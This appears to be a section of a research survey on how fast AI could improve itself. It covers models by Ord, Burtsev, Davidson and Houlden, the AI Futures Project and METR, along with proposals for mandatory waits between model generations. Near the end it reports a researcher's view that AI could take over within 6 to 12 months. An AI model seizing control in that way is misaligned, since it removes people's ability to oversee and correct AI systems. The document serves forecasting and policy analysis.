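Singular growth therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves that it occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Capability rises without limit as the generations pass.

Generation times of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years, so they meet the first condition. Times of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to meet it. Their sum passes 14 years by the millionth generation and has no upper limit.

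Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A, yet the case is not singular. In his other example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to capability, but this case is singular.

In practice, though, the first case is much faster. Starting from 1, capability in the first case grows to a number with more than 600 digits in just over two years. In the second case, it is still below 3 after two years and reaches infinity only after about a century.

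### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular is rare in smooth equations. It happens when the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log A, for example, but never under the power law. Once improvement comes in cycles, such growth requires only that a more capable system add more than proportionally to the next one and that generation times not shrink to zero. Ord therefore calls it the default.

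Suppose a new system arrives every year, and successive systems increase capability twofold, fourfold, 16-fold and 256-fold. The average doubling time falls from 12 months in the first year to 6, 3 and then 1.5. If this pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but capability is finite at every date because there is still only one generation a year. An observer who tracks only doubling times can't distinguish this from singular growth, so Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

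Ord's argument depends on there being some minimum generation time, though he has no measurement of it. The obvious objection is that some cycles of improvement are already very short. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that organises its work and gives it tools, in seconds. Ord has a reasonable answer. He expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same, like Chalmers's series of halving gains, which never adds up to much. At the other extreme, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

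### Solomonoff's example, with and without a minimum

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion through shrinking generation times. In Ord's version, AI systems take over the research that makes computers faster, and they take two years to double computing speed. They then run on the faster machines, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time approaches four years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

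The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling took 50% more research than the last, each generation would take three quarters as long as the one before, instead of half as long, and the explosion would take eight years.

Suppose no generation can take less than one month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in all. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. On the date when speed would have become infinite without this minimum, it is 64 times the starting level. From then on it grows exponentially, about 4,000-fold a year.

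| Shortest possible generation time | 1,000-fold increase | Million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 months | 48 months |
| 1 month | 51.5 months | 61.5 months |
| 3 months | 63 months | 93 months |
| 6 months | 84 months | 144 months |
| 12 months | 132 months | 252 months |

If each generation takes at least one month to build, there is no singularity, but a thousandfold increase is delayed by only three and a half months. A six-month minimum delays it by three years. The minimum matters more when the takeoff is defined as ending at a higher level, because more of the takeoff is then spent on generations that take the minimum time.

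These figures also assume that each generation is only twice as fast as the last, so any research capacity left over each month goes unused. If AI researchers instead put all of a month's work into the next system, the speedup between generations grows once the minimum applies. The sixth generation is 2.5 times as fast as the fifth, the seventh is ten times as fast as the sixth, and the eighth is more than 20 billion times as fast as the seventh, which suggests that the rule is no longer believable by then. The thousandfold increase then takes 49.5 months, only six weeks longer than with no minimum.

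A forecaster needs to know what happens to the gap when the generation time can't fall further. Ord finds it quite plausible that each generation would bring a fixed percentage gain. On that assumption, he describes an explosion that starts at the exponential rate of human research and speeds up as automation shortens the generation time. Growth settles into a much faster exponential when the generation time reaches its minimum, then levels off as AI approaches some limit.

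### A ceiling set by the delay

The length of the cycle also limits growth in a model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Time runs smoothly in this model, but research benefits only from the AI that existed one delay earlier:

rate of progress = baseline research × ease of further progress × boost from the AI of one delay ago

Burtsev borrows an idea from epidemiology, where the reproduction number is how many people each infected person infects. For AI, it measures how much further improvement a small improvement leads to. He calculates it as:

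reproduction number = (share of the gain that gets through × boost to research) / rise in difficulty

Suppose an improvement could make research 4% more productive, but only half of that gain reaches the next system after evaluation and training. If the same improvement also uses up easy discoveries and so lowers research productivity by 1%, the reproduction number is 2% divided by 1%, or 2. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

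Burtsev notes that this is close to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' work. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, every gain gets through, and Jones's law holds, then the boost is λ, the rise in difficulty is β, and the reproduction number is r, the returns to research.

What the delay adds is a limit on speed. However much research a company does, a small gain can grow at a rate of at most:

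ln(reproduction number) / delay

A gain can be multiplied by the reproduction number at most once per delay, the time a generation takes to build. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, a gain can grow at most fourfold in a year. More researchers and chips bring growth closer to this ceiling but can't raise it, whereas cutting the delay to three months would raise the ceiling to 16-fold. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month delay, the ceiling is 21% a year, so AI progress could become self-amplifying without anyone noticing much change.

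### From 72 years to under half a year

Burtsev illustrates the model with scenarios that differ only in how strongly better AI speeds up research. He measures capability as a fraction of the distance from today's AI to the limit of current methods, with human level at 0.5 and superhuman level at 0.8. The table's first column gives the factor by which each further tenth of that distance multiplies research productivity when all gains get through.

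| Boost to research per tenth of the distance | Reproduction number at human level | Years to human level | Years from human level to superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 1.05 | 0.12 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.35 | 0.74 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 1.8 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Stronger feedback shortens the second stage far more than the first because its effect accumulates. In the third row, small gains are already fading when AI reaches human level, yet the transition to superhuman AI takes 12 years instead of 72 because research remains more productive after earlier gains.

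Burtsev stresses that these numbers are illustrations, and they depend heavily on his assumptions. He set the 24 years to match expert surveys that put human-level AI at around 2050. The 72 years follow from where he placed the human-level and superhuman marks and from his assumption that the pace of progress falls with the square of the remaining distance. Without feedback, progress is at a quarter of its starting pace at human level and a twenty-fifth at the superhuman mark. Moving the superhuman mark from 0.8 to 0.7 would cut the 72 years to 32, and moving it to 0.9 would raise them to 192. Nobody has measured the boost to research on this scale, and Burtsev chose its values to produce different kinds of takeoff.

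In the fastest scenario, the transition from human-level to superhuman AI takes less than the six-month delay used in every scenario, so nothing that AI learns after reaching human level can affect research before superhuman AI arrives. The scenario therefore assumes that systems still below human level make research about 160 times as fast as it would be without them. This is possible in principle, since AI abilities are uneven, but it is a much stronger assumption than that human-level AI would speed up research.

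Burtsev also considers several developers who learn from one another. As with the linked loops of software and chips in the previous section, the group can be self-amplifying even when no member is. In his examples, which again use invented figures, the transition takes 2.8 years when developers share ideas openly and the delay is six months, but 6.1 years when laboratories are secretive and the delay is less than four months. The secretive laboratories take longer because the shorter delay doesn't make up for the ideas that fail to spread.

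### The stages of a real cycle

Developers build a new model in roughly five stages. They look for better methods, then pretrain the model, mostly on text. In post-training, they use techniques such as reinforcement learning to turn it into a useful assistant or agent. They then test its abilities and safety, and release it.

Little public information exists on how long these stages take. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) gives about three months for training and one to two years between a company's frontier models, though companies now release models more often. No comparable public figures exist for post-training or testing, and Burtsev's figure of six months for the whole delay is a guess.

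An example shows why the separate stages matter. Suppose research takes six months, pretraining takes three, and post-training, testing and release take one month each, so a generation takes a year.

| Speed of research | Generation time |
|---|---|
| As now | 12 months |
| Twice as fast | 9 months |
| Ten times as fast | 6.6 months |
| Unlimited | 6 months |

Speeding up research tenfold makes the cycle less than twice as fast. To get the cycle below six months, the company would have to shorten the other stages.

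A company could also overlap generations by starting research for the next model while the current one trains. But frequent releases don't prove that the cycle is short. A company that starts a new project every three months will release a model every three months, even if each takes a year to build. The speed of the transition depends on how soon a better model contributes to its successors.

Public release isn't strictly part of the cycle either, because a company can use a model for its own research before anyone else has access. The commentator Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. Such a pause keeps the models from customers but doesn't in itself slow the research they are used for.

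### Whether retraining would block an explosion

Pretraining looks like the hardest of these stages to shorten. If developers must spend three months training each generation from scratch, an intelligence explosion within weeks seems impossible. Tom Davidson examines this objection in the Forethought paper, which he describes as a rough research note.

Davidson's first argument is that developers can use better algorithms to shorten training. If training efficiency doubles, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. He roughly estimates that, without retraining, software would have to double five times for the pace of progress to double, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.2. With retraining, the pace doubles only after a sixth doubling of software, which the company uses to halve the length of the training run. Progress still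 accelerates, but the time to infinity in the model rises by about 20%.

Retraining slows progress more in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would double the pace of progress without retraining, two would be needed with it, and the time to infinity would rise by about 70%. The argument also assumes that as training runs get shorter, they can use more chips at once. Davidson says retraining could slow progress much more if they can't.

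He then builds a simple numerical model of what happens after AI takes over all AI research. In the model, software efficiency at first doubles about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025, and the company divides its computing power equally between research and continual retraining. The table shows how many months software efficiency takes to reach infinity, for different lengths of the training run that produced the first AI able to do all the research.

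| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day run | 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the numerical model, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer under the first argument. The results differ because the first argument assumes that companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI does all the research. In the model, full automation comes suddenly, while runs are still long. If automation is gradual, retraining should therefore cause less delay.

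Davidson concludes that retraining wouldn't prevent acceleration but would make an explosion in under ten months unlikely if training runs still took three months. However, both of his calculations let training times shrink towards zero, an assumption Ord doubts. If training runs had a minimum length, the level of software would never reach infinity, and progress at very high levels would be slower than the table implies.

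However, Davidson's model leaves out improvements that need no new pretraining. Better tools, more efficient ways of running a model and further post-training can all increase the amount of research an existing model does. If enough of the progress came this way, months of pretraining would hardly matter. It is unknown how much could come this way before the underlying model became the limit.

### A deliberate wait between generations

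Companies or governments could also lengthen the cycle on purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to make future ones more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

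Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh reports that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

How much the build time slows progress depends on whether research continues during the wait. In Solomonoff's example with a one-month minimum, a thousandfold increase needs ten generations and takes 51.5 months. If all research stopped during each wait, nine waits of two months would add 18 months. But the proposal allows research to continue with older models. The previous system in the example is half as fast as the new one, so it does half the work the new one would have done, and a two-month wait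 adds only one month.

| Wait after each generation | Research stops during the wait | Research continues with older systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 months | 51.5 months |
| 14 days | 55.6 months | 52.4 months |
| 60 days | 69.5 months | 56 months |
| 90 days | 78.5 months | 58.5 months |

If research continues during the wait, a 60-day wait adds four and a half months and a 90-day wait adds seven. The last few generations lose almost no time, because by then even a system from two or three generations back can finish the research within the one-month minimum. Without that minimum, even a 14-day wait would rule out singular growth, because research could never use a system newer than the wait allowed. Growth could still be very fast.

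Two more detailed calculations give similar delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, since both used models from the AI Futures Project.

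The real delay could be smaller, because Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models. A company could therefore keep using a series of small upgrades, none of them large enough to trigger the wait.

In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations are needed, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

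Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The postponement is three times as long as its waiting period, but Lifland's model implies it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement happens once and research continues throughout, whereas the waiting period would apply to every generation.

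*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post, compares deployment lags with a cap on the share of computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. It slightly favours the cap but treats combining the two as ideal, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more of its effect later. A two-month-old model is only about 11% behind the newest one if capability doubles every year, but 75% behind if it doubles every month.

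## Running the full models to get a duration

Forecasters estimate the duration by combining the returns to research, the bottlenecks and the cycle time in one model and running it many times with different values. The main models start and stop at different levels of AI ability. Some start when AI can write all of a company's code, and others when it can do all of the company's research.

### Davidson and Houlden's four inputs

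Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, presents one of the simplest models. It starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that from then on, the company's stock of chips stays fixed and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. The model has four inputs.

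| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel work (q) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, q, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles. It is 0.3 in the median case because Davidson and Houlden set λ, the exponent for duplicated work, at 0.6 and assume that labour and experiments each contribute half of research effort. Their r also counts only the contribution of labour, so it already allows for the fixed stock of chips. They reached an r of 1.2 by making upward and downward adjustments to the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition.

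They tried several ways of estimating the initial speed-up. One uses the same exponents. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Having researchers who think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, which is more because faster thinking causes no duplication. Together, these make software progress 15 times as fast.

They also used a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers were asked directly how much such AI would speed up overall progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. To reach that average with no new chips, software would have to improve ten times as fast. When the researchers separately estimated each source of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied that software would improve 28 times as fast.

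Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy gains. They measure the speed-up against 2020–2024, so it would include the roughly twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026.

### The simulation loop

The model measures progress in doublings of software, including gains in ability that are worth as much as extra copies. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that it accounts for half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. With the chips fixed, all progress has to come from software, so matching a year of ordinary AI progress takes eight doublings instead of four.

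The simulation repeats three steps:

1. Double the level of software, and add the time this took to the total.
2. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(q × (1/r − 1)).
3. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

Without the third step, this would be the power law with a growth exponent of 1 + q × (1 − 1/r), which is 1.05 in the median case. The third step makes the exponent fall as software improves.

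### One case worked by hand

In the median case, software at first doubles eight times as fast as before, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The limit is 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings, so r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, with each doubling. The second doubling takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)), or 0.966, times as long as the first, which is 11 days. The table shows the rest of the run.

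| Doublings completed | Years of ordinary AI progress | r during the latest doubling | Length of the latest doubling | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 11 days |
| 8 | 1 | 1.10 | 9.4 days | 2.7 months |
| 16 | 2 | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 5 months |
| 24 | 3 | 0.89 | 9.4 days | 7.3 months |
| 32 | 4 | 0.78 | 13 days | 10.3 months |
| 40 | 5 | 0.67 | 24 days | 15 months |
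| 48 | 6 | 0.56 | 67 days | 26 months |

Progress speeds up for about 15 doublings, until r falls below 1, and then slows down. The company makes about 4.4 years of ordinary progress in the first 12 months. The sixth year's worth of progress takes 11 months, so by then AI is improving at about its old pace, although the company still has no new chips.

Six years of ordinary progress would be a millionfold increase in effective compute. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI system, each four times as fast and far more capable. These systems would be about three times as far above the best human expert as that expert is above the median one. If he is right, the median run takes a little over two years to go from full automation to AI far above human level. Growth in computing power would shorten that time.

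### What the full set of simulations gives

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with random values from the ranges above. They give the share of runs that fit a certain amount of ordinary AI progress into a year or less, and the share that fit it into four months or less.

| Ordinary AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

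They round the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and ask readers not to trust the exact numbers. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

The one-year results depend mostly on the initial speed-up in software progress. If the pace then stayed constant, making three years of AI progress in one year would take a sixfold speed-up. About 60% of the values in Davidson and Houlden's range are at least that high. Ten years of progress would take a 20-fold speed-up, and about 17% of the values reach it. These shares almost match the simulation results, so runs that accelerate and runs that slow down largely cancel out over a year.

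The feedback loop matters more over four months. At a constant pace, three years of progress in four months would need an 18-fold speed-up. Only about 21% of the values are that high, but 41% of the simulations reach three years of progress in that time. Ten years of progress would need a 60-fold speed-up at a constant pace, which is outside the range of values.

Davidson and Houlden also tested two variations. The first added the time needed to retrain models, which barely changed the results. In the second, AI sped up research gradually over five years before full automation. This raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, mainly because this version starts with a higher r and a more distant limit.

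### How far away the limits are

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limits of software in two parts. They suppose that developers train the first AI able to do all AI research with 10^28 operations. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24, so human learning would be about 10,000 times as efficient as the AI's training. They allow for a difference of anywhere from 100 to 1 million times.

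They then list ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people:

- The brain gets little data for its size, and more data could make training 10 to 100,000 times as efficient.
- People spend much of their lives learning things that don't help with AI research, which is worth a factor of 3 to 10.
- Better teaching material might be worth a factor of 3 to 300.
- Computers don't have some of the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals, which is worth a factor of 3 to 100.
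- Combining the genetic advantages of different people might be worth a factor of 3 to 10.
- Better learning algorithms might be worth a factor of 3 to 30.
- Copies of an AI could share information directly, which might be worth a factor of 3 to 10.

Multiplying these together gives a range from nearly 10,000-fold to about 10^14-fold. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the distance to human efficiency gives a total of 6 to 16 tenfold gains. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each tenfold gain as a year of progress.

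In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that most of these ranges had little support. They asked why better learning algorithms should contribute at most a factor of 30, rather than 300 or three million, since the known laws of physics hardly limit the figure. They also worried that the formal simulation would make readers think there was more evidence than there was.

Davidson agreed that the distance to the limits was far more uncertain than the model allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He got the figures by asking knowledgeable people to guess, but he thought they still had some value. Ten years of progress would require a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, which is large by the standards of past AI research, so r could easily fall below 1 on the way.

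How much this uncertainty matters depends on r. The next table shows how many years of ordinary progress the model gives in the first twelve months, with the other inputs set to their medians.

| Distance to the limit | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 11 years | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| 16 years | 5.2 | 14.7 |
| 30 years | 6.7 | 27 |
| No limit | Infinite after 11 months | Infinite after 3.3 months |

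If r starts at 1.2, moving the limit from 16 to 30 years of progress away adds only a year and a half of progress. If r starts at 2.4, software gets most of the way to the limit within a year, so the amount of progress depends almost entirely on where the limit is. The objection therefore weakens the 20% estimate for ten years of progress much more than the 60% estimate for three.

In the model, a more distant limit also makes r fall more slowly from the first doubling, long before software gets near the limit. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that r might instead stay high until software is close to its limit, or fall much earlier because further gains need very large experiments. In the median run, progress speeds up for nearly two tenfold gains in efficiency and then continues at a slower pace. The economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that the explosion would last for more than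 one tenfold gain.

### Two earlier forecasts

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric report used a much broader model. It estimated how much training AI would need to reach human level by comparing AI with the brain. It then divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to rise for AI to go from doing 20% of them to all of them. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's settings put human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and updating the inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The 2025 model leaves out hardware research and partial automation to study software research after full automation in more detail.

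In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a much faster takeoff, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later explained that when they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

*AI 2027* estimates the length of takeoff by listing milestones between its start and end, estimating how long human researchers would take to get from each to the next, and dividing by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, if a step would take people ten years and AI makes progress 20 times as fast on average, the step takes six months. The result depends heavily on the assumed speed-ups, which according to Forethought were 5-fold for an AI that can do all the coding and 417-fold for one that surpasses people at AI research.

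*AI 2027* also made a mistake about diminishing returns in its model of when coding would be automated. It implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, as if problems never got harder. The AI Futures Project corrected this in its next model and lowered its estimates of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Together, these changes made the predicted date for automated coding about two years later. Other changes, including a limit on computing power for experiments, added about three more years.

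### The AI Futures Model and research taste

The AI Futures Project published that next model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It has three stages:

- In the first, AI progresses until it can replace all of a company's programmers. The original version predicted this milestone, the automated coder, from METR's time horizons.
- In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. At that point it is a superhuman AI researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers.
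- In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence and eventually approaches the limits of intelligence.

Research taste is so important because chips limit the other skills. In the median case, the elasticity of substitution between coding labour and computing power is about 0.87, so extra coding labour eventually adds very little. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable and needs no more chips. The model therefore multiplies the two:

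research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

The best researchers' taste is worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's in the original model. The AI Futures Project estimated how fast AI taste would improve partly from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

Two exponents determine whether taste alone can keep progress accelerating. In the median case, each doubling of efficiency improves taste by a factor of 2^0.248 (19%) but makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^0.315 (24%). Because difficulty grows faster than taste, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the last. The ratio of the exponents, 0.248/0.315 = 0.79, works like r, in that doublings get shorter only if it is above 1.

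The AI Futures Project found that taste alone caused acceleration in 38% of its simulations. In 17%, each doubling took at most 0.7 times as long as the last, which is about the rate in *AI 2027*. A run without this acceleration can still reach superintelligence because the company keeps buying chips. Very slow takeoffs are therefore less common than in the *AI 2027* model, which kept the stock of chips fixed.

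Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the model's creators, used different settings and then adjusted the results. With Lifland's settings, the median time from automated coder to superintelligence was about five years. The transition had a 26% chance of taking less than a year and a 43% chance of taking less than three. In his own forecast, he raised these chances to 30% and 60% and lowered the median to two years. He expected a faster takeoff partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought companies with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

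Kokotajlo's median was a year and a half. He trusted the model less for takeoff speed than for the date of automated coding. He also questioned the model's result that takeoff is faster when automated coding comes sooner, since a later start would give companies more time to build computing power.

The difference between the model's five years and Lifland's two comes from his judgment about things the model leaves out. Those omissions are real, but nobody has tested whether three years is the right correction.

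### How the forecast changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In January it fixed an error in its comparison with *AI 2027*, which made the new model's takeoff slightly slower. That month it also clarified how its forecasts had changed since the scenario.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario fitted into one year would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to take longer than that because growth in computing power and staff would slow, before allowing for any speed-up from AI. By July, newer data had raised the estimated pace from 65% to about 75%.

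In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Lifland moved his median date for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028, also earlier than before. Both did so because METR's time horizons had been doubling faster than they had assumed and because new coding agents had impressed them. Their median dates for AI that matches the best experts at nearly everything became about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo also made small changes to his takeoff settings, which sped up the takeoff slightly.

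*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two ways of predicting when coding would be automated. One extrapolates AI company revenue, and the other how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version of the second, Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that automated coding would need a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be automated around May 2028.

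The August version also simulated the training runs that companies need before they can use better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. But new tests of research taste led Lifland to expect AI's taste to improve slightly faster. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, adjusted for factors outside the model. He capped many simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because automated hardware research should prevent very long ones. He also gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months, to allow for steps that companies can't do in parallel.

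### The November revision

METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the group, had given a chance of under 4% that the speed-up would be that large by November. In August he had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

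They compared several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| The effect of each ECI point on research keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Recent growth in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks continues | Late 2027 |
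| Growth in the speed-up that staff report continues | Mid-2028 |

They also used a simple model of Davidson's, which takes about a year to reach superintelligence if software progress can sustain its own acceleration.

The February date is the least convincing. The new evidence had just contradicted the model's forecasts, and the date relies on the small share of runs that matched that evidence. If those runs sped up for different reasons than Anthropic did, their later course is weak evidence for the date. The median moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. They tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods depend less on the model's structure, but several of them use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

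In the November forecast, the group also put the chance that AI would match the best experts at virtually every mental task before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster. If it did, it would reach that level less than a year after a superhuman AI researcher that arrived in 2027.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence doesn't support this step. People who expect slow progress often agree that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that this will soon give AI the same ability in other fields, where developers may struggle to collect the data they need. METR measured only the automation of AI research, so its findings can't settle that dispute. This is a strong objection to the 35–65% estimate, because the AI Futures Project itself describes its model's conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. The objection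 doesn't count against the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Tadepalli also suggests that more computing power for experiments may have caused much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out only faster growth in computing power for training as a cause. If Tadepalli is right, AI assistance has had less effect than METR estimated, and all the dates in the table above are probably too early.

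### METR's model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published one with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its main equation is:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do 90% of research tasks, the same staff can spend ten times as long on each remaining task.

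The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. He also assumes that raising f from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

In a rough calculation with middle values, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa starts with efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, the increase would take 5.7 years and end in late 2031. In the full model, automation speeds up research, while harder problems and slower growth in computing power and staff slow it down. Its median date is in the second half of 2032.

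Kwa's result is slower mainly because his model leaves out two steps in the AI Futures Model. In that model, AI eventually does all the coding and then surpasses people in research taste, which raises the value of every experiment. Kwa also gives labour only 12% to 35% of the weight in research effort. With an α of 0.2, automating 99% of tasks makes research only 2.5 times as fast as it would be with the same staff and chips but no automation, compared with a median speed-up of 8-fold in Davidson and Houlden.

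Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, and he presents the model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, not of takeoff. If superhuman taste makes research far more efficient, takeoff could be faster than his model implies. Even with the conservative assumptions, efficiency rises at least 1,000-fold by 2035 in most of his simulations. The date depends most on β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, and on how much automation each gain in effective compute brings. With β at 0.9, near the top of his range, the median date only moves to 2034.

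Kwa's model also avoids a weakness of the original AI Futures Model, which relied on time horizons to predict when coding would be automated. He found that the predicted date could move from 2028 to 2049 if he changed one setting, how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. The two methods added in August reduced this sensitivity.

### How experts' forecasts have done

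People who follow AI closely have also changed their expectations. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's report. The researcher Paul Christiano, who earlier argued for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

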